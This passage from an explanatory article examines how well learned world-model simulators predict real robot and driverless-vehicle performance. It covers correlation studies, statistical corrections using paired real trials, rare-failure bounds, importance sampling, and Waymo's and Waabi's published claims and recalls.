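Several studies that report excellent agreement used no real robot. *PrimeSim* compared its results for eight policies with those from LIBERO, a conventional simulator, and found a correlation of 0.99 and an average gap of 2.8 percentage points across 300 matched starting states. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.994 with RoboTwin across five versions of a policy, after adapting its model with 1,000 runs of the tasks being tested.

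The first version of WorldGym, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), also used LIBERO. It found that the world model preserved the policies' ranking but underestimated success rates for actions like those in its training data and overestimated them for unfamiliar ones. This is worrying when testing a new policy, because the policy with the most unusual behaviour gets the most inflated score.

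| Study | Referent | What it compares | Correlation | Scorer of simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Real robot | 1 policy under several kinds of change | 0.86 | People |
| Li, Zhu and colleagues | Real robot | 4 policies, average of 3 tasks | 0.94 | Gemini 2.0 |
| Tu and colleagues | Real robots | 6 policies | 0.98 | GPT-5 |
| *PrimeSim* | LIBERO | 8 policies | 0.99 | A trained classifier |
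| *Pelican-Sim 1.0* | RoboTwin | 5 versions of a policy | 0.99 | A fine-tuned vision-language model |

A conventional simulator is a convenient referent because it can restart from exactly the same state and its data show with certainty whether the cup is on the plate. But a high correlation with it shows only that the network has learned to imitate another simulator. In the tests by Li, Zhu and colleagues, RoboTwin's correlation with reality was 0.41, so a network that copied RoboTwin perfectly would also have scored 0.41.

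Conventional simulators can do much better than that. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models to turn a video of a real scene into objects with shapes, masses and friction, then simulates them with an ordinary physics program. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, the average correlation with real-robot results was 0.91 and the MMRV was 0.018. These figures can't be compared directly with those for the video models because the tasks and policies differ, but developers of a learned simulator can't assume that the conventional alternative is poor.

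### How little a few policies prove

A correlation calculated from eight policies is very uncertain. The standard way to find its interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts r to a scale on which the errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.9 and n = 8 policies, z is 1.47 and its standard error is 0.45. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of z and converting back to r gives a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 0.98, so the simulator could be excellent or mediocre. With 30 policies and the same r, the interval would run from 0.80 to 0.95.

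The same calculation for the six policies of Tu and colleagues gives an interval of about 0.84 to nearly 1, which is still strong. The interval for Veo's 0.86 includes zero, with or without ordinary scenes as a fifth point alongside the four kinds of change. These intervals may be too narrow, because the formula treats the policies as independent draws, and successive versions of one policy have much in common.

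The correlation also depends on which policies a team chooses to test. Suppose a simulator's success rates have a random error with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, because the team included some very bad ones, the expected correlation is about 0.95. If the policies are all serious candidates and their real rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, it is about 0.45, even though the simulator is equally accurate. A developer can therefore raise the correlation by including a few very bad policies, so a team choosing between two good ones needs to know the error in percentage points.

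The next policy may also be unlike all those in the study. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a fault in the model. A policy trained inside the simulator is especially likely to do either. The shuttle company should therefore test some policies trained in its simulator and report the errors for those policies separately.

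Success rates measured in real trials are uncertain too. A policy that succeeds in half of 80 trials has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 percentage points either way, so researchers may conclude that the simulator ranked two policies wrongly when there were too few real trials to show which policy is better.

### Many simulated trials and a few real ones

If simulated success rates are cheap but biased, and real ones are unbiased but expensive, a team can use the real ones to correct the simulated ones. The statistical method is called *prediction-powered inference*. Astronomers can use it when a computer has classified thousands of galaxies as spiral or not and people have checked a few of them. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots. The estimate is

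real success rate ≈ simulated success rate over all scenes + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired scenes

where each result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the shuttle company simulates 10,000 dockings and 71% succeed. It picks 100 of those scenes at random and runs them on the track, where 80 succeed. In the simulator, 72 of the same 100 had succeeded. The simulator is therefore about 8 points too pessimistic, and the corrected estimate is 79%.

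How much the simulator helps depends on how often individual pairs agree. Suppose the software really succeeds 80% of the time and 100 pairs turn out like this:

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 75 | 5 |
| Real failure | 5 | 15 |

The simulated and real outcomes agree in 90% of pairs, and the disagreements are evenly split, so the simulator's success rate equals the real one. The real trials alone would give a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 0.040. The corrected estimate uses the real-minus-simulated difference, which is +1 in 5% of pairs, −1 in another 5% and 0 in the rest. This difference has a variance of 0.10, so its mean has a standard error of √(0.10 / 100), or about 0.032. The 10,000 simulated runs add almost nothing to that standard error.

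So an unusually good simulator and 10,000 extra simulated runs narrow the interval by only a fifth. The company would get the same precision from 160 real trials and no simulator. Running a million simulations would not help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs. To reduce the standard error to 0.01, the company would need 1,000 pairs, compared with 1,600 real trials without the simulator.

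If fewer than 84% of the pairs agreed, the correction would be noisier than the real results alone, so using the simulator would make the estimate worse. The company can avoid most of this loss by giving the simulated results less weight when they predict real results poorly. With the best weight in the example above, the standard error would be 0.029.

Badithela and colleagues saved a similar share of hardware trials, 20% to 25%, when they used a physics simulator rather than a learned one to evaluate two kinds of policy for robot arms. In one of their examples, the gap between simulation and reality was so large that the simulator gave no benefit. They also offer a hedged version of their method, which uses a quarter of the permitted error rate for an interval based only on the real trials, to guard against a bad simulator.

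The method's strength is that its intervals remain valid however wrong the simulator is, although a bad simulator makes them wider. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that hold for small samples. This matters when a team has 20 pairs and no disagreements, because the simple formula would give the correction a standard error of zero even though simulated and real results could still disagree in one scene in ten.

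This protection holds only if the company chooses the paired scenes at random from the same population as the simulated ones, so it can't leave out scenes that are hard to stage. The correction also applies to only one policy, so the company must run new track trials when it retrains its docking software. When it retrains the simulator, it can keep the track results and repeat only the simulated half of each pair, provided it has not trained or selected the simulator on those scenes.

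The simulator and the track both give a success rate of 80%, but the table of pairs shows that the simulator predicted only 15 of the 20 real failures. A company that used the simulator to look for failures would miss a quarter of them. If a failure is so rare that it never occurs in the real runs, the pairs can't show whether the simulator would have predicted it.

### Limits on the error in each situation

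Prediction-powered inference corrects an average, which can be right even when the simulator is badly wrong in some situations, such as wet evenings. The quantile-curve method of Lin and colleagues bounds the error across individual situations. Paired trials provide the data this method needs if the company repeats them within each situation.

Suppose the company defines 200 situations, each a combination of stop, weather and time of day, and carries out ten real dockings in each. In one situation, eight of the ten real dockings succeed, while the simulated success rate is 60%, so the observed gap is 20 percentage points. But eight successes out of ten are compatible with a real rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the method records the largest gap that range allows, 37 points. With 80 successes in 100 dockings, the range would shrink to roughly 71% to 87%, and the recorded gap to 27 points.

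The company then sorts the 200 recorded gaps. To cover a share τ of new situations, it reads off the gap at position

γτ + (1 − γ)

in the sorted list, where γ is the average confidence level of the ranges. With 95% ranges and a target of 90%, the position is 0.905, so the company takes the gap that 90.5% of the situations do not exceed. Having only 200 situations still weakens the guarantee considerably. Higher confidence levels bring the position closer to the target but widen every range. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest using higher levels for situations with more real runs, where extra confidence costs little.

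One real run per situation isn't enough to show whether a simulator's predicted success rates are right. If every docking has a 50% chance of success, a single run in each situation produces the same mixture of successes and failures as it would if half of the situations always succeeded and the other half always failed. A simulator that predicted 50% everywhere would be exactly right in the first case but wrong by 50 percentage points in every situation in the second. A company that can't repeat a situation can pool similar ones, such as all wet evenings, but any limit on the simulator's error then applies to the group and may hide a large error at one stop.

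## What simulation can show about rare failures

Paired trials can correct a simulator's success rate when failures are common enough to occur in a hundred runs. The failures that determine whether a driverless vehicle is safe are much rarer. Suppose the shuttle company's software fails dangerously in one out of 100,000 scenarios, each 20 seconds of driving. The company's 8,000 hours of recordings contain about 1.4 million scenarios. Even if the software in the recordings failed at the same rate, the network would have been trained on only about 14 failures, spread over several causes.

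### Failure-free trials and the rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To show that its software fails in at most one scenario out of 100,000, the shuttle company needs 300,000 scenarios in a row without a failure. At 100 scenarios a day, that takes more than eight years. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the company needs about 474,000 scenarios in total.

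In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety on American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, because the relative error is 1.96/√x for x deaths. At the human fatality rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock recommended other methods, including simulation,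 but warned that even these might not establish safety before release.

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the first of RAND's figures. That is more than enough to compare rates of serious injury. Waymo's statistics for surface streets imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone.

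The total also pools miles from years of software versions. That is reasonable for measuring the service's record so far, but the rule of three applies only if every trial tests the same system, and a new release starts with no miles.

### A cause the simulator can't produce

A simulator can generate test miles for a new release overnight. Suppose half of the shuttle's failures happen when a child runs out from behind a parked van, and the other half when low sun reflects off a wet road and hides a cyclist from the camera. The company's video network can generate the child, but its wet roads never glare enough to hide anyone. The real failure rate is 10 per million scenarios, and the simulated rate is 5. The table shows what the company would conclude if its simulator produced exactly the expected number of failures.

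| Simulated scenarios | Failures | 95% interval, per million scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 million | 50 | 3.7 to 6.6 |
| 100 million | 500 | 4.6 to 5.5 |

Only the shortest run gives an interval that contains the real rate. With more computing, the company becomes surer of 1 in 200,000, which is wrong by a factor of two. The expected squared error of the estimate has two parts:

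(simulated rate − real rate)² + simulated rate × (1 − simulated rate) / n

The number of scenarios, n, appears only in the second part, the sampling error. Increasing n from 1 million to 100 million makes the sampling error ten times smaller but reduces the typical total error by only about 9%.

False collisions can be just as damaging as missed ones. If the network produced a false collision once in 1,000 scenarios, false failures would outnumber genuine ones 200 to 1. The accident-trained model in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* produced false collisions far more often than that.

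The company also cannot detect errors this small with paired trials. If it ran 1,000 pairs and every simulated outcome matched the real one, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the rate of disagreement, which is 300 times the failure rate the company wants to estimate.

### Importance sampling

Most simulated driving is uneventful, so engineers often simulate dangerous scenes more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. The method is called *importance sampling*. If a scene x has probability p(x) on the road and the engineers generate it with probability q(x), then

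failure rate ≈ average over all runs of [1 for a failure, 0 otherwise] × p(x) / q(x)

Suppose a child runs out in one scenario out of 10,000, and the shuttle hits the child in one of every 20 such scenarios, so the simulated rate is 1 in 200,000. Ordinary simulation needs about 20 million scenarios to produce 100 of these failures. If the engineers instead make a child run out in half of all scenarios, they weight each failure by (1/10,000) / (1/2), or 1/5,000. After 4,000 scenarios they can expect 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × (1/5,000) / 4,000, again 1 in 200,000. They reach the same precision with 1/5,000 of the computing.

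The estimate converges faster, but to the same wrong value, because the simulator records a 0 for every scene with glare and 0 times any weight is still 0. The method also needs p(x), the real frequency of children running out, which someone has to measure on the street. If children run out three times as often as the engineers assume, the estimate is too low by a factor of three.

A learned simulator adds another difficulty, because half of the 4,000 runs now show a scene that was rare in the network's training data. Some teams go further and use an algorithm to search for the scenes in which the software fails most. Like training a policy in the simulator, such a search tends to exploit the simulator's errors, but it favours errors that make the software look worse. It may return a long list of crashes that could happen only in the simulator.

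### Finding a failure and finding none

Engineers can check a failure found in simulation by rebuilding the scene on a track, with a foam van and a dummy, and seeing whether the real shuttle fails too. Google DeepMind did this kind of check on the hazards its Veo simulator predicted for a robot. If the real shuttle brakes in time, the engineers have spent an afternoon and found a fault in their simulator. If the shuttle fails, the failure is real even if the simulator is biased and wrong about most scenes.

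A simulated run without failures gives engineers nothing to confirm, and how much it should reassure them depends on how often the simulator would show the failure if the software had the fault. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an even chance that new software mishandles a certain dangerous scene, and the simulated run goes smoothly. If the simulator shows such failures in only 9% of cases, the rate at which Vista generated collisions in the survivorship-bias study, the probability of a fault falls only from 50% to about 48%. At the accident-trained model's rate of 86%, it falls to about 12%, ignoring false alarms. Repeating the run adds little if the simulator misses the failure for the same reason each time.

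Checking a repair has the same problem. When engineers rewrite the software and the simulated crash disappears, they are again relying on an absence of failures. This absence is stronger evidence, though, because the simulator produced the crash with the old software.

### Replaying known failures

Engineers can measure how sensitive a simulator is by testing it on past failures that are not in its training data. The shuttle company would start the simulator from the images recorded a few seconds before each failure and let the software version that failed drive again. It would do the same with similar encounters that the software handled well, to count false failures.

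Chance affects each run, as in other paired trials, so the company has to run each case many times. It also has to check that the simulated failure has the same cause as the original. If glare caused the original failure, a simulated shuttle that hits the cyclist because its brakes respond late has not reproduced it.

The company may have only a dozen failures. If the simulator reproduced 9 of 12, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 43% to 95%. The list also leaves out causes nobody has encountered yet. The company can learn something about those by testing each new failure from the road in the existing simulator, before retraining it, and recording how often the simulator could have produced the failure in advance.

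The survivorship-bias study came close to this test, but its simulators followed the recorded path, so no driving software made any decisions. Robotics researchers can run the test more easily, because their policies fail often enough that ordinary paired trials include many failures.

Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software in simulation. The software avoided every fatal crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the collisions when it replaced the other driver. These results are evidence about how the software handles other people's mistakes, but they can't show whether the simulator would reproduce Waymo's own mistakes. The first result also follows partly from the test's design, since software that keeps to the speed limit will not start a crash that began with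 speeding.

### What driving companies have measured

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, has published one of the few numerical claims about how closely a driving simulator matches reality. Its founder, Urtasun (2025), distinguishes in *Simulator realism* between simulators that can catch software bugs, those that can show where a system will fail, and those good enough to support a safety case. Urtasun argues that comparing overall statistics can't show that a simulator is one of the last two kinds. A truck might brake hard as often in simulation as on the road, but for different reasons: scraps of tyre on the road, and pedestrians it falsely detects in simulation.

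Waabi therefore compares individual drives. It rebuilds a recorded scene, lets the same software drive in the simulated version, and compares the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi's simulator, Waabi World, has a score of 99.7%. In Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun explains that when a truck advances 30 metres in a second, the simulator can predict where everything will be within 10 centimetres. The company works with snippets of about 20 seconds, in which the truck covers 600 metres. If the error grows in proportion to distance, it reaches about 1.8 metres, half the width of a lane. An error of that size hardly matters for planning a motorway exit, but it could determine whether the truck clips a car on the hard shoulder.

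The score supports a narrower claim than Urtasun's, which is that it is "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully replicates real driving. The five examples in the post, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%, are lane changes, merges and an exit, and the post doesn't give the number of tests behind the average. A rare failure barely changes such an average. If 999 drives scored 99.8% and the thousandth scored 50% because the simulator missed a crash, the average would fall by 0.05 percentage points. Waabi's method is still the right one for the purpose, and the company could apply it to drives in which its software made a mistake and publish those scores separately.

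Waymo's February 2026 announcement of its world model makes a larger claim with less measurement to support it. Waymo calls the simulator "hyper-realistic" and says that simulating rare events creates a more rigorous safety benchmark. Its evidence is a set of videos, which show that the model can generate a lion, a fire or a car-sized tumbleweed, but not whether Waymo's software would respond to a real one as it does to a simulated one. The company may well have measured this internally.

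Other developers have published scores that are less directly related to failure rates. Wayve, a British company, measured how closely video from its GAIA-2 model (2025) resembles real video and whether vehicles appear where the user placed them. Nvidia tested whether video from its Cosmos models (2025) is consistent across camera views and follows a commanded path. A simulator could score well on all of these measures without ever generating a collision.

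The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest begun in 2023, tests how realistically simulated road users move. Each entry receives about a second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score depends on how probable the real motion is among those versions, including speeds, gaps and collisions. Because the recordings contain hardly any collisions, a simulator in which nobody collides does well on that part of the score. Thirty-two versions are also too few to assess rare events, since an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each version would appear in only about 3% of scenes. A high score is good evidence that a simulator produces realistic everyday traffic, which a safety test also needs.

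### Floods and closed lanes

Two Waymo recalls in 2026 show the kind of hazard that driverless cars still first encounter on the road. Such recalls don't require a garage visit, because Waymo owns the cars and changes the software or the conditions in which they may drive.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's filing, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped its cars from driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood.

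The videos that Waymo had published in February include a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it. The filing doesn't mention simulation, so we can't conclude from it that the simulator failed. Realistic pictures of water would not have been enough to expose the fault, because the car detected the water. A useful flood simulator would also have to represent the water's depth and its effect on the car. If the simulated car always came out on the other side, slowing down and driving on would count as a success.

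The other recall concerned motorways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Motorway driving began to resume on 25 June, and all 3,871 vehicles had an update by 29 June.

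*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that eight similar incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California banned the company's driverless cars from its motorways, and Waymo then withdrew them from motorways nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a final remedy. The company's favourable injury statistics cover only surface streets, so they don't apply to this problem.

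An earlier repair may not have worked either. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* links the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A year after the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that most of the reported incidents came after the update. That doesn't prove the update failed, because the later period may be longer and include far more driving. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to compare the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after it.

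The July filing describes the repair for construction zones but not how Waymo tested it. The 13 events in the filing would make a good replay test. Waymo's simulator can already follow a recorded drive and then continue with generated images, so engineers could start it just before each closed lane and run the software from before the repair. If the simulator reproduced all 13 failures, and the 13 were independent, they could say with 95% confidence that it reproduces at least 79% of such failures. The events probably weren't independent, since seven happened on one day in one region and five on another day in Phoenix, perhaps at the same few roadworks. A simulator that reproduced all 13 might therefore still not reproduce a failure at a closure with different cones and a different road layout.
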